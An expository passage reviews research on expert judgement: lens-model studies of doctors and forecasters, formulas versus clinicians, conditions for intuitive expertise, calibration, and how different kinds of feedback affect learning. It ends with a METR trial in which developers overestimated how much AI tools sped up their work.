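Stewart, Roebber and Bosart (1997), in *The Importance of the Task in Analyzing Expert Judgment*, found that forecasts of temperature and precipitation were highly accurate and that forecasters agreed closely. Accuracy varied much more between tasks than between forecasters, and it closely tracked how predictable the task was. Stewart and his colleagues attribute the high accuracy to the quality of the information and to the guidance forecasters get from a computer model. That guidance could also explain some of the agreement, since people who start from the same computer forecast tend to reach similar forecasts. Most rare risks lack these conditions, so the accuracy of daily weather forecasters is weak evidence of how well other experts will judge those risks.

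#### Checking weights against outcomes

Kirwan and colleagues describe a study of pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung, in which the researchers had the results of a definitive X-ray of the lung's arteries. Heart rate was the clinical sign that best predicted the X-ray result, but the doctors gave it the least weight. Senior faculty members varied as much as students in how they weighted the signs.

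In *Diagnosing Physician Error*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2022) studied how emergency doctors decide whether to test a patient for a heart attack. They trained a machine-learning model on hospital records to predict which patients would turn out to have one, then compared its predictions with the doctors' choices. Doctors tested many patients whose risk was predictably low and failed to test others whose risk was predictably high. They gave too much weight to signs people associate with heart attacks, particularly chest pain, and too little to risk that could be seen only by combining many less obvious variables.

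Untested patients have no test result to compare with the model's prediction, so the model might have missed something that a doctor at the bedside could see. Mullainathan and Obermeyer therefore checked what later happened to high-risk patients who went untested, and found high rates of heart problems and death. They also compared shifts whose staff tested more readily with shifts whose staff tested less, and got similar results. Such checks need very many patients and a harm that appears soon after the decision.

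### Consistency on repeated cases

The radiologists judged every ulcer twice, and the correlations between their first and second judgements ranged from 0.60 to 0.92. In most of the studies that Kirwan and colleagues reviewed, the correlation was above 0.7, although in some tasks a few doctors' repeated judgements had no detectable relation to each other. The time between judgements seems to make little difference. When seven physicians judged the same paper patients a year apart, the correlation between the two occasions was 0.70, compared with 0.76 for duplicates within one occasion. But short intervals can make experts look too consistent, because they may remember their answers. The two most consistent microburst forecasters saw the repeated storms after a few minutes, while the others waited about a week.

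Inconsistency also accounts for some of the disagreement between experts. If two doctors follow the same policy but each has a repeat correlation of 0.60, random variation alone will limit the correlation between their judgements to about 0.60. The least consistent radiologist had a repeat correlation of 0.60, but the median correlation between radiologists was 0.38, so most pairs must also have differed in how they used the signs.

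The microburst forecasters who received the cue values seem to have disagreed more because they applied their weights inconsistently than because their weights differed. The weighted sums fitted to different forecasters' judgements correlated very highly with one another, while the parts of the judgements that the sums did not explain hardly correlated at all. Most of these forecasters would have agreed closely if they had applied their own weights consistently. The exception was the least consistent of the seven, who gave most weight to the notch in the echo and little to the descending core.

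An organisation can reduce random inconsistency by averaging several judgements of the same case, but averaging does not correct a consistent error, such as doctors giving too little weight to heart rate.

### What experts know about their own weights

Some of the strongest evidence that experts misdescribe their own judgements comes from a study of 89 rheumatologists. Formulas fitted to the doctors' judgements explained 73% of the variation in them. On a new set of patients, the formulas explained 88%, while the weights that the doctors stated after finishing all their judgements explained 34%. A formula normally fits new cases less well than old ones, so 88% is surprisingly high, but even 73% is more than twice 34%. Kirwan and colleagues add that stated weights may predict a doctor's judgements no better than giving every cue the same weight.

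The microburst forecasters objected when the researchers told them that a weighted sum described their forecasts. They said they worked in two stages. If the descending core and the collapse of the storm were both weak, they gave a low probability whatever the other signs showed. Otherwise, they used the other signs to judge how strong the downdraught would be. The researchers turned this into a formula, using a table that the forecasters drew up. The formula predicted the forecasts less well than the weighted sum for six of the seven forecasters and equally well for the seventh. The test was not decisive, because only 18 of the 75 storms fell in the part of the table where the other signs were not supposed to matter.

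Experts have some knowledge of how they weight cues. The microburst forecasters agreed when the researchers showed them that the descending core had counted most. Harries found that the weights doctors stated moderately matched the weights she fitted, though the doctors tended to exaggerate the importance of certain cues. Many of Reilly and Doherty's students could pick out their own fitted weights from a set, which suggests that people may know more than they can put into words. Harries tested that explanation for the mismatch between stated and fitted weights on general practitioners and rejected it. She also rejected the possibility that the mismatch came from using a linear formula.

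Another of her experiments suggests that the doctors might have been describing what they looked at. Thirty of them chose which pieces of information to see about each patient before making a decision. The importance they said they gave each piece matched their choices of what to see better than it matched what changed their decisions. A doctor who always checks a patient's weight, for example, may come to think of it as important even if it seldom affects what the doctor prescribes.

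A doctor's description of how they diagnose can also be nearly right and still mislead colleagues. Kirwan and colleagues describe two general practitioners who diagnosed middle-ear infections from the appearance of the eardrum. The rules they stated fitted their own diagnoses almost as well as rules derived from those diagnoses did (87% against 91% for the first doctor, and 84% against 88% for the second). The two would agree on about 80% of cases under their stated rules, but on 58% under the derived rules. In practice, the first doctor diagnosed an infection only if the eardrum was red, while the second also diagnosed one if it was pink or its blood vessels stood out.

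Harries likewise found that doctors' stated weights agreed with each other more than their fitted weights did. People who compare only their explanations are therefore likely to overestimate how much they agree. Experts can usefully say which cues matter and in which direction, but the sizes of the weights are better estimated from their judgements of actual cases.

### Replacing the expert with a formula

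If experts are inconsistent and don't know how much weight they give each cue, it may be better to let them choose the cues and have a formula combine them. Meehl (1954), in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, reviewed about 20 studies that compared clinicians with statistical formulas at predicting outcomes such as success in training or recovery from mental illness. The formulas almost always did at least as well as the clinicians.

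Those formulas had weights fitted to known outcomes. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, tested bootstrapping, which instead fits formulas to the experts' own judgements. Twenty-nine clinicians had used personality-test profiles to judge whether 861 patients were psychotic or neurotic. The clinicians' judgements had an average correlation of 0.28 with the actual diagnoses, and the formulas fitted to those judgements averaged 0.31.

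Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, asked how much a formula's weights matter. He compared judges' predictions with those of several formulas, including some that used random weights with the correct signs. Each number in the table is a correlation with the outcome, and the last column is for weights fitted to some outcomes and tested on others.

| Prediction | Judges | Formula fitted to judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Formula fitted to outcomes |
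|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Graduate students' grades (Illinois) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings of students (Oregon) | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Formulas with equal weights predicted outcomes more accurately than the judges in all three tasks, and more accurately than formulas fitted to the outcomes in two. Formulas with random weights did about as well as those fitted to the judges, or better. In these tasks, then, the judges' weights contributed little to accuracy, and the formulas gained most of their advantage by applying sensible cues in the right direction every time.

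#### Why equal weights work

Suppose the best formula for predicting an outcome gives two cues weights of 2 and 1, and that the cues are unrelated and measured on comparable scales. The correlation between the sum with the best weights and the sum with equal weights is

(2 × 1 + 1 × 1) / (√(2² + 1²) × √(1² + 1²)) = 3/√10 ≈ 0.95

This correlation replaces matching, or G, in the lens model equation, so equal weights achieve 95% of the accuracy of the best weights. If the two cues correlate at 0.5, the figure rises to 98%, because cases that score high on one cue tend to score high on the other, and it matters less which cue gets the greater weight.

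Equal weights have another advantage in small samples. Fitted weights partly reflect chance features of the cases used to estimate them, which will not recur in new cases, while equal weights don't depend on the sample. Dawes's table fits this explanation. Fitted weights predicted clearly better than equal weights in the task with 861 patients, but slightly worse in the task of predicting the grades of 90 students.

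Equal weighting fails if one cue matters far more than the rest or if someone gets the direction of a cue wrong. Equal weights achieve only 77% of the possible accuracy when the best weights are 10 and 1, and 32% when the best weights are 2 and −1.

#### What remains for the expert

In *Expert Measurement and Mechanical Combination* (Einhorn, 1972), three pathologists examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system, all of whom had since died. They rated several features of each tissue sample and then the overall severity of the disease. The overall ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients had lived, but a formula that combined the ratings of the separate features did predict survival. The pathologists could see relevant features in the tissue that a formula could not have measured, but they did not combine them well.

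This arrangement depends on experts rating the features reliably. The microburst forecasters could not reliably rate the descending core, and no choice of weights would have fixed a formula that used those ratings.

*Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 studies from medicine and psychology and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate than experts on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies and experts in 6% to 16%. In many of the others the two were similarly accurate, so a formula often saves effort more than it improves accuracy.

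Weather forecasters again do better than most experts. Stewart found that they were more accurate than a computer forecasting model in daily use and about as accurate as a linear regression. Novak, Bailey and colleagues, in *Precipitation and Temperature Forecast Performance at the Weather Prediction Center*, also report that human forecasts improved on the raw output of individual weather models. Raw output is easier to improve on than a formula such as Stewart's regression, because nobody has corrected it statistically for the model's past errors.

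#### Missing outcomes and decisive features

Most of the evidence for formulas comes from tasks with plenty of outcomes. Weights can't be fitted to outcomes that haven't been observed, and a formula fitted to an expert's judgements instead will keep the expert's systematic errors. A formula based on the doctors who neglected heart rate would neglect it in every patient. The cues can still be weighted equally, but then experts' opinion alone determines which cues to include and whether each one raises or lowers the risk.

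Adding up cues also produces a score, not a probability. The score may correctly rank one reactor design as riskier than another, but determining whether the risk is 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000 requires either observed outcomes or a separate judgement about how scores correspond to probabilities.

Meehl himself described a second difficulty, which is that a formula can omit a rare but decisive fact. Suppose a formula correctly gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema on a given evening, and an observer then learns that the professor has just broken a leg. The observer should ignore the formula, which omits broken legs because they were too rare in the data. Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1989), in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment*, reply that experts who are allowed to overrule a formula tend to find too many such exceptions and lose accuracy as a result.

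That reply is strongest when a long record shows how often overruling the formula has helped. A short record leaves more of the important conditions unobserved. On the morning of Challenger's last flight, the launch site was much colder than at any earlier shuttle launch, and engineers at the booster manufacturer had advised against launching because they feared cold would stiffen the O-rings. None of the 24 earlier flights had launched in comparable cold, so a formula fitted to them would have lacked the data to estimate its effect.

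## Where expert judgement is reliable and where it degrades

The engineers who advised against launching Challenger in the cold had never seen cold destroy a shuttle. They were right, but one correct warning is weak evidence that experts can judge dangers they have not experienced, especially since people remember this warning because an accident followed. Psychologists have more evidence on the broader question of which kinds of task allow people to become good judges.

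### Valid cues and enough practice

Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, started from opposite views of experts. Klein had studied fire commanders, who usually thought of one plan, imagined carrying it out and acted on it if they saw no problem. Kahneman had assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. The training school's results showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, but he felt as sure as before that he understood each candidate.

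After several years of discussion, they agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition, meaning a judgement that comes to mind without deliberate reasoning:

- The environment must contain valid cues. Things the expert could observe must have a stable relationship with what happens later, or with what an action would lead to.
- The expert must have had enough opportunity to learn those relationships, through long practice with quick and unambiguous feedback.

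Both conditions follow from the psychologist Herbert Simon's view that skilled intuition is recognition. A cue reminds the expert of a pattern from earlier cases, and the pattern supplies the answer. An expert can't learn such a pattern if nothing observable reliably precedes the outcome, or if they have seen too few cases. Nurses in neonatal intensive care seem to meet both conditions. Some could detect life-threatening infections in infants before blood tests came back positive, although at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers who asked them about specific cases found several cues that were missing from the medical literature, and a few that were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Nurses at a second hospital confirmed the findings.

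The evidence of skill in such jobs is often less exact than the evidence of failure. Kahneman and Klein acknowledge that researchers in Klein's tradition usually identify experts by their colleagues' opinions, while those in Kahneman's compare experts with the best available formula. The best fire commander in a department could still do worse than a formula.

The conditions also apply only to intuition. An engineer who works out how a rubber seal behaves in the cold is not relying on a familiar pattern, so a lack of practice with cold launches would not by itself make the reasoning wrong.

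### Uncertain environments and invalid ones

An environment can be uncertain and still have valid cues, as in poker. Suppose a player needs one more heart for a flush (five cards of one suit), with one card to come. Nine of the 46 unseen cards are hearts, so the chance of a flush is 9/46, or about 20%. If staying in costs $20 and the pot holds $100, the average gain is 0.196 × 100 − 0.804 × 20, or about $3.50, assuming that the flush would win and no more betting follows. The player will lose this bet about four times in five, but will come out ahead over many similar bets.

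Kahneman and Klein think public information is unlikely to predict how a particular company's shares will perform, because the price would already reflect any information that could. Practice therefore can't teach people which shares will beat the market, though it can teach them which poker bets are favourable.

The lens model's measure of predictability, Re, does not capture this difference well. Re is low in poker because the player's cards predict the outcome of a single hand poorly, but the player who says 20% is still perfectly calibrated. Similarly, it may be impossible to predict the year of a reactor accident even if stable causes keep the yearly probability fairly constant.

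Rarity makes valid cues harder to learn. Kahneman and Klein describe predicting loan defaults as a low-validity task because so few loans default. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 borrowers default, and a warning sign appears in 9 of those 10 but also in 99 of the 990 who repay. Borrowers with the sign have an 8.3% risk of default, compared with 0.1% for the others. A loan officer will still see borrowers with the sign repay 11 times out of 12, and may conclude that the sign is worthless. A bank that compared the default rates of the two groups in its records would find the sign very useful.

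### When experience differs from the cases to be judged

The psychologist Robin Hogarth introduced the terms "kind" and "wicked" for environments that help or hinder learning. *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) defines them by comparing the setting in which people gain experience with the setting in which they use it. An environment is kind if the two settings match apart from random error, and wicked if they differ systematically. The table gives the paper's six cases, using the example of a manager who judges job candidates.

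| Experience compared with the cases to be judged | Type | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The same | Kind | Test scores predict job performance perfectly |
| The same apart from random error | Kind | Test scores predict job performance imperfectly |
| Some relevant cases are missing | Wicked | The manager never sees how rejected candidates would have performed |
| Some past cases no longer arise | Wicked | The strongest candidates have stopped applying, and the manager does not know |
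| Only partly the same | Wicked | The people hired receive special mentoring, which improves their performance |
| Nothing in common | Wicked | The manager judges candidates by their looks, which are unrelated to performance |

Poker is kind in this sense, because deals differ only by chance. Hogarth and colleagues point out that a kind environment with a lot of random error can be harder to predict than a wicked one. But more experience reduces the effect of random error, though it may not help with a systematic difference. The shuttle's first 24 flights were a wicked environment for judging the 25th because none had launched in comparable cold.

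Hogarth's best-known example is a New York physician of the early 20th century who was famous for recognising typhoid before other symptoms appeared. He felt patients' tongues, without washing his hands between patients, and predicted who would develop the disease. His predictions kept coming true because he was infecting the patients.

Hogarth's term "wicked" covers both missing and misleading feedback, which can have different effects. An expert who gets no feedback may remain ignorant, but the physician who unknowingly infected patients with the typhoid he had predicted had reason to become more confident with each case. Shuttle flights that returned safely despite eroded seals could have misled NASA's managers in the same way.

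Shanteau's *Competence in experts* (1992) offers a third account, based on the features of tasks. He argues that researchers reached conflicting conclusions about experts because they studied different kinds of expert. Decision researchers had mostly studied experts who judge behaviour, such as clinical psychologists, while cognitive scientists had mostly studied experts in stable subjects such as physics. In Kahneman and Klein's summary of his lists, livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots and grain inspectors performed well, whereas stockbrokers, court judges and intelligence analysts performed poorly. The successful occupations tended to have predictable outcomes, good feedback and material that does not change while the expert is judging it.

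Shanteau's features are useful for comparing occupations, but they do not show which feature produces the skill. Unchanging material does not seem essential, because Kahneman and Klein count firefighting as a fairly high-validity environment even though fires change by the minute. Kahneman and Klein's two conditions give a reason why some of Shanteau's features matter, and Hogarth's framework helps identify what an expert's experience has left out.

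### Calibration in four professions

Weather forecasters give the clearest example of good calibration. Murphy and Winkler (1977) concluded in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature* that American forecasters could give reliable probabilities for rain and for maximum and minimum temperatures. Larrick and Feiler (2015) report in *Expertise in Decision Making* that when the forecasters gave rain a 90% chance, it rained 90% of the time. Experienced bridge players and people who bet on horses are also almost perfectly calibrated. In studies of other judgements, though, people who say they are 90% confident are typically right about 70% of the time.

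Weather forecasters make forecasts for years, and each time they find out within a day whether it rained, by the same definition. Their forecasts do not affect the weather, whereas an engineer whose warning leads the operator to replace a part never learns whether the old part would have failed.

Physicians have many valid cues, but the probabilities they estimate can still be far too high. Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead (1981) found that physicians greatly overestimated the probability of pneumonia. Morgan and colleagues (2021) found that clinicians overestimated the probability of disease both before and after test results. Poor feedback is one possible reason. Larrick and Feiler note that emergency doctors see the immediate result of their decisions but often miss the long-term consequences, which also depend on later treatment and on what the patient does. The patients who come back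 are also not a representative sample.

Physicians may also overstate the probability of pneumonia partly to justify treatment, because missing a case usually does more harm than treating someone who does not have it. These overestimates could still rank patients correctly by risk, but they would mislead anyone who used them as probabilities.

Political experts did badly on long-term questions in Tetlock's 2005 study. Kahneman and Klein report that the experts forecast no better than untrained newspaper readers, while Larrick and Feiler describe them as marginally better than novices. Kahneman and Klein conclude that large historical developments are too complex to forecast. To illustrate this, they ask readers to imagine the 20th century if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female.

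The comparison does not support so strong a conclusion, because experts and newspaper readers might both have missed cues that would have helped. In the lens model, low accuracy can come from an unpredictable environment or from a poor match between how judges weight cues and how well those cues predict the outcome. Comparing two groups of inaccurate judges does not distinguish between these explanations.

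Intelligence analysts, who also forecast political events, did much better in a study by Mandel and Barnes (2014). Their forecasts were good but underconfident, meaning that their probabilities were less extreme than their accuracy justified. Shanteau had placed intelligence analysts among the poor performers. These findings may differ because they concern different kinds of questions. Kahneman and Klein note that analysts can get plenty of feedback on short-term judgements, but that feedback on their long-term ones is late, sparse and ambiguous. An expert's occupation is therefore a poor guide to how well they will answer a particular question.

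Calibration is also a less fair test when the events share a cause. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982) showed in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* that people who learn each outcome before making the next judgement should always expect their own probabilities to match observed frequencies. Without such feedback, they should expect a match for interchangeable events only if they consider the events independent.

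Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 10% chance that 100 reactors share a design flaw. Each reactor would have a 10% chance of an accident with the flaw and no chance without it. The engineer should estimate each reactor's probability of an accident as 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. But the observed frequency will probably be either zero or near 10%, so the estimate will look badly calibrated even if the reasoning was perfect. An engineer who learned the outcomes one at a time could revise the later estimates.

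### The argument from scarcity

These findings suggest an argument that experts on rare events have no special skill:

1. People become skilled at judging the probability of an event only through feedback on events of that kind.
2. Rare events provide no such feedback, or too little to learn from.
3. Experts on rare events are therefore not skilled at judging their probability.

Kahneman and Klein's account supports the first premise for intuitive judgements. If an engineer feels that a reactor is safe only because it seems familiar, that feeling deserves little weight. The premise is more doubtful for judgements based on calculation or other people's records.

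The second premise depends on whose experience counts. A disease that one physician sees once in a career may have thousands of recorded cases worldwide. Larrick and Feiler call this collective learning, and point out that trainees can study rare cases in detail and pilots can practise emergencies in simulators. This answers the argument for events that are rare in one place but recorded elsewhere, though not for events that have never happened. A profession can also pass on its mistakes, as doctors did with bloodletting for centuries.

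#### Knowledge of mechanisms

Experts may be able to judge an unfamiliar danger because they know what causes it, and there is good evidence that they do think about causes. According to Larrick and Feiler, kidney specialists faced with complex symptoms use basic science more than medical students do, and expert physicists approach problems through underlying principles, while novices look at surface features. However, these studies do not show that probabilities based on causal reasoning are accurate.

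Challenger's engineers knew that cold could stiffen the O-rings, but they could not tell from this whether the chance of disaster was 1 in 3 or 1 in 300. A model of a mechanism can also omit an important cause. Before the financial crisis, many firms used a formula called the Gaussian copula to estimate how likely investments were to fail together. Larrick and Feiler explain that this approach left out how mortgage failures could spread as house prices fell.

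#### Skill at the parts of a problem

This objection has the best evidence. The Reactor Safety Study estimated the risk of a core melt from the failure rates of parts. Its estimate was within a factor of about four of the rate later observed, though that rate is based on only three accidents. Even with an error of that size, the estimate was useful for an event that nobody had been able to count.

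Experts who judge individual factors well may still combine them badly, as Einhorn's pathologists did with their useful ratings of tissue features. The analysts on the Reactor Safety Study avoided this particular problem by calculating the overall risk rather than judging it directly.

#### Transfer from similar cases

Evidence that skill transfers between fields or tasks is weaker. Larrick and Feiler report that experts who excel in one field seldom do as well in another. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) trained people to give calibrated probabilities and found that the improvement carried over modestly to several related tasks but not to two others. About a third of the participants had used probabilities well on some tasks before the training.

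General statistical principles seem to transfer more easily. Larrick and Feiler describe research in which brief training on the law of large numbers, the principle that averages from larger samples are more reliable, improved people's reasoning about a variety of everyday decisions. The research measured the quality of their reasoning, so it doesn't show whether the training would make estimates of a catastrophe more accurate.

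The lack of observed outcomes is the strongest reason to doubt an expert who gives a single unexplained probability for something that has never happened. It is a much weaker reason to doubt an estimate built from the failure rates of parts, because other people can check those rates and how the expert combined them.

### Confidence and seniority

When people can't score an expert, they may rely on the expert's confidence or seniority. Confidence is a poor guide partly because it depends more on how well the evidence fits together than on how good it is. Suppose three observers report that a volcano is quiet, but all rely on the same faulty sensor. Someone who reads all three reports may feel more certain than someone who reads one, although the extra reports add no evidence. Kahneman and Klein also argue that people can't tell from how an intuition feels whether it comes from experience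 or from a misleading mental shortcut.

Knowing more can increase confidence as fast as it increases accuracy. Larrick and Feiler describe a study in which information technology specialists and undergraduates answered questions about the specialists' field, such as how many Americans used online banking. For each question, they gave a range that they were 90% sure contained the answer. The specialists' estimates were more accurate, but their ranges were narrower, and both groups' ranges contained the answer less than half the time. The most confident expert does tend to be more accurate than the others, but by much less than the difference in confidence implies.

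People who have done a job longer have not necessarily learned more. Larrick and Feiler note that people stop improving when their work no longer challenges them, so a doctor who spends thousands of hours on elementary cases may remain unprepared for difficult ones. Long experience is even less informative about rare events. An engineer who has spent 30 years at a plant without an accident can conclude from that record only that the annual risk there is probably below about 10%.

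Having predicted one disaster is weak evidence of skill unless the person's other predictions are also on record, because someone who often predicts disasters will occasionally be right. Denrell and Fang, cited by Larrick and Feiler, found that economists whose extreme predictions came true did much worse than others in their later predictions.

### Reliable on one question, unreliable on the next

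Kahneman and Klein call skill that covers only some of a professional's tasks "fractionated expertise", and they believe most expertise is like this. Weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail. Auditors who are good at checking money owed to a company may be much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Shanteau and Dalgleish (2010), in *Expertise of Court Judges*, likewise argue that researchers should assess experts on the specific tasks they perform.

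Questions that sound almost the same can differ greatly in difficulty. A financial analyst may be able to estimate what a company is worth but unable to predict whether its share price will rise. Larrick and Feiler attribute this difference to competition. Skilled analysts have already used the available cues to set the price, so those cues are of little use for predicting its next change. Knowing the company well can still make an analyst too confident about its shares.

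The way evidence is presented also affects experts' accuracy. In a study of skin diseases, trainee doctors made more accurate diagnoses when they read a list of the visible signs before seeing a photograph. Family doctors and dermatologists did worse with the list, even though everything on it was correct. They seem to have had their own routine for finding the relevant signs, which the list disrupted. Organisations may therefore get worse judgements from experienced specialists by giving them a standard summary than by letting them examine the original evidence.

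Experts can also meet cases that their experience does not cover. Kahneman and Klein give the example of firefighters in a burning skyscraper whose structural supports have unexpectedly lost some of their heat shielding. Good experts often notice that such a case is unusual, even if they can't estimate what will happen. Klein's impression is that engineers and weather forecasters usually refuse questions outside their competence and know which colleagues to ask instead, though he gives no measurements.

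Knowledge can keep people from noticing what is new. In an experiment that Larrick and Feiler describe, consumers who knew a lot about the subject learned less about a new allergy medicine than consumers who knew little, apparently because they assumed they had nothing to learn. When the researchers signalled that the information was new, the knowledgeable consumers paid closer attention and learned more than the others. Telling experts exactly how a hazard differs from the ones they know might also help, but an experiment on consumers is only indirect evidence for that.

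## What feedback teaches experts, and what can replace missing outcomes

Practice improves an expert's judgement only if the expert learns something useful from past cases. Suppose a physician sees a patient who has a sore throat and a fever but no swollen glands. The physician estimates a 60% chance of strep throat, a bacterial infection that a laboratory can confirm by culturing a throat swab. The physician could then receive three kinds of feedback:

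- Outcome feedback is what happened after the judgement. In this case, the culture comes back negative.
- Cognitive feedback describes the physician's own judgements. Over the last 100 patients, for example, fever raised the physician's estimates by 30 percentage points and swollen glands raised them by 5.
- Task information describes how the cues are in fact related to the disease. Laboratory records might show that fever raises the chance of strep by 10 points and swollen glands raise it by 20.

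If a physician estimates a 60% chance of a positive throat culture and the culture is negative, that one result can't show that the estimate was too high or which cue the physician misjudged. *A Five-Year Experience With Throat Cultures* (Shank and Powell, 1984) reports 3,982 cultures from a family practice, of which 16% were positive. At that rate, if half the patients had swollen glands, a physician who remembered every result would need about 200 cultures to estimate the difference in positive rates between patients with and without swollen glands to within 10 percentage points, and about 800 to estimate it to within 5. Task information, which tells the physician how cues relate to outcomes, provides this estimate at once from results other people have already collected.

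Cognitive feedback might reveal that the physician barely uses swollen glands, but not whether that is a mistake.

### Which kind of feedback helps

Karelaia and Hogarth compared people's accuracy at the start and end of practice, which lasted 103 trials on average. Accuracy, measured as the correlation between judgements and outcomes, rose by an average of 0.18 from a starting level of 0.41. Some environments offered more than one kind of feedback, so they count in more than one row of the table.

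| Feedback during practice | Environments | Accuracy at the start | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| Outcome feedback | 99 | 0.44 | 0.15 |
| Cognitive feedback | 25 | 0.34 | 0.21 |
| Task information | 33 | 0.23 | 0.29 |

The gains are not directly comparable, because people who received task information started with the lowest accuracy and had the most room to improve. People who received no feedback gained almost as much, although that average comes from only ten environments. After adjusting for starting level, number of cues and other task features, Karelaia and Hogarth found that task information added about 0.1 to the product of matching (how closely people's weights resemble the best ones) and consistency. They found no evidence that outcome feedback or cognitive feedback improved performance.

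Even the result for task information is limited, because it was significant for matching and consistency combined but not for accuracy itself. It also rests mainly on comparisons between studies, whose tasks may have differed in ways the adjustment did not account for.

Older experiments in which cognitive feedback seemed to work well used the term more broadly, to include information about the task. Dhami and Mumpower describe a 1965 experiment in which Todd and Hammond showed people, after each of eight blocks of 25 judgements, how well each cue predicted the outcome and how they had used that cue. These people became significantly more accurate than others who received only outcome feedback. Balzer, Doherty and O'Connor reviewed such research in 1989 and concluded that describing people's judgements to them does little good unless they also learn about the task.

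Outcome feedback can make judgements worse. The psychologist Berndt Brehmer suggested that people in unpredictable tasks keep changing how they use the cues, trying to do better. Because chance affects each outcome, they can't tell whether a change has helped, and they become less consistent. A physician might start ignoring fever after two feverish patients test negative, then rely on it again after the next one tests positive. Outcome feedback is more useful in simple tasks, such as those with only two cues.

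### Teaching physicians to estimate probabilities

*Comparing Methods of Learning Clinical Prediction from Case Simulations* (Tape, Kripal and Wigton, 1992) tested feedback on 60 medical students, who used five risk factors to estimate patients' risk of dying from heart disease. The students judged 40 cases from patient records, practised on 173 simulated cases and then judged another 40 from records. During practice, some saw the correct probability for each case, some saw the correct weights for the risk factors beside their own, some saw both and some saw neither.

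Students who saw the correct probabilities became much better at distinguishing high-risk patients from low-risk ones, and their estimates came closer to the overall death rate. Students who saw only the weights did no better than those without feedback. This conflicts with the meta-analysis, because the correct weights are task information. The relationships in this task were straightforward, and Tape and colleagues suggest that weights help more when relationships are complex and people don't know how to combine the cues.

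Being told the correct probability also teaches more than being told a single outcome. A student who estimated a patient's risk of death at 30% can correct the estimate immediately on learning that the risk was 12%, but would learn little from hearing that the patient survived. However, somebody must first calculate the 12% from many patients' outcomes, so this method can't be used directly for a danger that has no such record.

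Experienced physicians can improve too. In *Teaching Old Dogs New Tricks* (Wigton, Poses and colleagues, 1990), 11 student-health physicians received a one-hour lecture, three sessions of computer feedback and monthly reports of the percentage of throat cultures that were positive. They became better at predicting culture results for simulated patients. *Controlled Trial Using Computerized Feedback to Improve Physicians' Diagnostic Judgments* (Poses, 1992) also reported promising results from a similar combination with 14 physicians. Both programmes combined several methods, so it is unclear which produced the improvement.

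Better probability estimates did not lead to fewer prescriptions. *You Can Lead a Horse to Water* (Poses, Cebul and Wigton, 1995) examined how physicians at a Pennsylvania clinic assessed and treated real patients with sore throats before and after training of this kind. The physicians had been overestimating the probability of strep, and the training greatly reduced this error. Yet they prescribed antibiotics to 100 of 290 patients (34.5%) before the training and 90 of 225 (40%) after it. This increase could easily be due to chance, but the data make a fall of more than about 3 percentage points unlikely. The physicians also still differed from one another in how often they prescribed. At a Nebraska clinic, where physicians heard a standard lecture instead, estimates and treatment decisions changed little. The analysis was retrospective, and only the Pennsylvania clinic received the training.

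One possible explanation is that the physicians' estimates stayed above the level at which they were willing to treat. A physician who prescribes whenever the chance of strep exceeds 20% will prescribe whether the estimate is 60% or 30%. Physicians may also prescribe for reasons unrelated to the probability, such as a patient's expectations. *Effect on Antibiotic Prescribing of Repeated Clinical Prompts*, another randomised trial, found that reminders to use a sore-throat score produced only a non-significant reduction in unnecessary antibiotics. An organisation that trains experts to judge risk should therefore check separately whether their decisions change.

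### When acting on a judgement hides the outcome

In many jobs, acting on a judgement removes the evidence that would have tested it. Physicians treating sore throats can avoid this problem, because they can culture a throat swab whether or not they prescribe antibiotics. In *Confidence in Judgment* (1978), Einhorn and Hogarth asked why people remain confident in judgements that are often wrong. They argued that people usually see only the results of the option they chose, and that their own actions influence those results.

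Suppose an engineer inspects 1,000 pumps, judges 200 of them dangerous and has all 200 replaced. Of the 800 pumps left running, 20 fail within a year. The table shows three possibilities for the 200 replaced pumps.

| Accuracy of the warnings | Replaced, would have failed | Replaced, would have kept working | Left running, failed | Left running, kept working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 200 | 0 | 20 | 780 |
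| 15% correct | 30 | 170 | 20 | 780 |
| All wrong | 0 | 200 | 20 | 780 |

The engineer can count only the pumps in the last two columns, which are the same in every row. The number of false alarms could be anything from 0 to 200. If all the warnings were wrong, the pumps judged dangerous were safer than the rest, but the engineer could still correctly report that 97.5% of the pumps judged safe had kept working. An engineer who assumes that every replacement prevented a failure will become more confident with each replacement.

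Hiring managers don't see how rejected candidates would have performed. If 80% of applicants would do the job well, a manager who chooses at random will find that about 80% of the people hired do well, and may credit this to good judgement.

Experts can sometimes recover the missing outcomes. The engineer could run a random sample of the replaced pumps on a test bench. If 6 of 40 failed, the share of correct warnings would probably be between 6% and 30%, which rules out both extremes in the table. Experts can also count false alarms when the precaution doesn't affect the danger. Evacuating a town does not stop a volcano from erupting, so volcanologists can still find out whether their warning was correct. But if a company withholds a product because it might cause a disaster, nobody learns whether it would have caused one.

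### Software developers and AI tools

People can also misjudge their own work even when they see the results every day. METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, has run two randomised trials of how AI tools affect programmers (METR, 2026). In the first, in early 2025, 16 experienced developers completed 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. In fact, tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

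Outside experts' forecasts were no more accurate. Economists predicted that AI would reduce the time by 39%, and machine-learning researchers predicted 38%.

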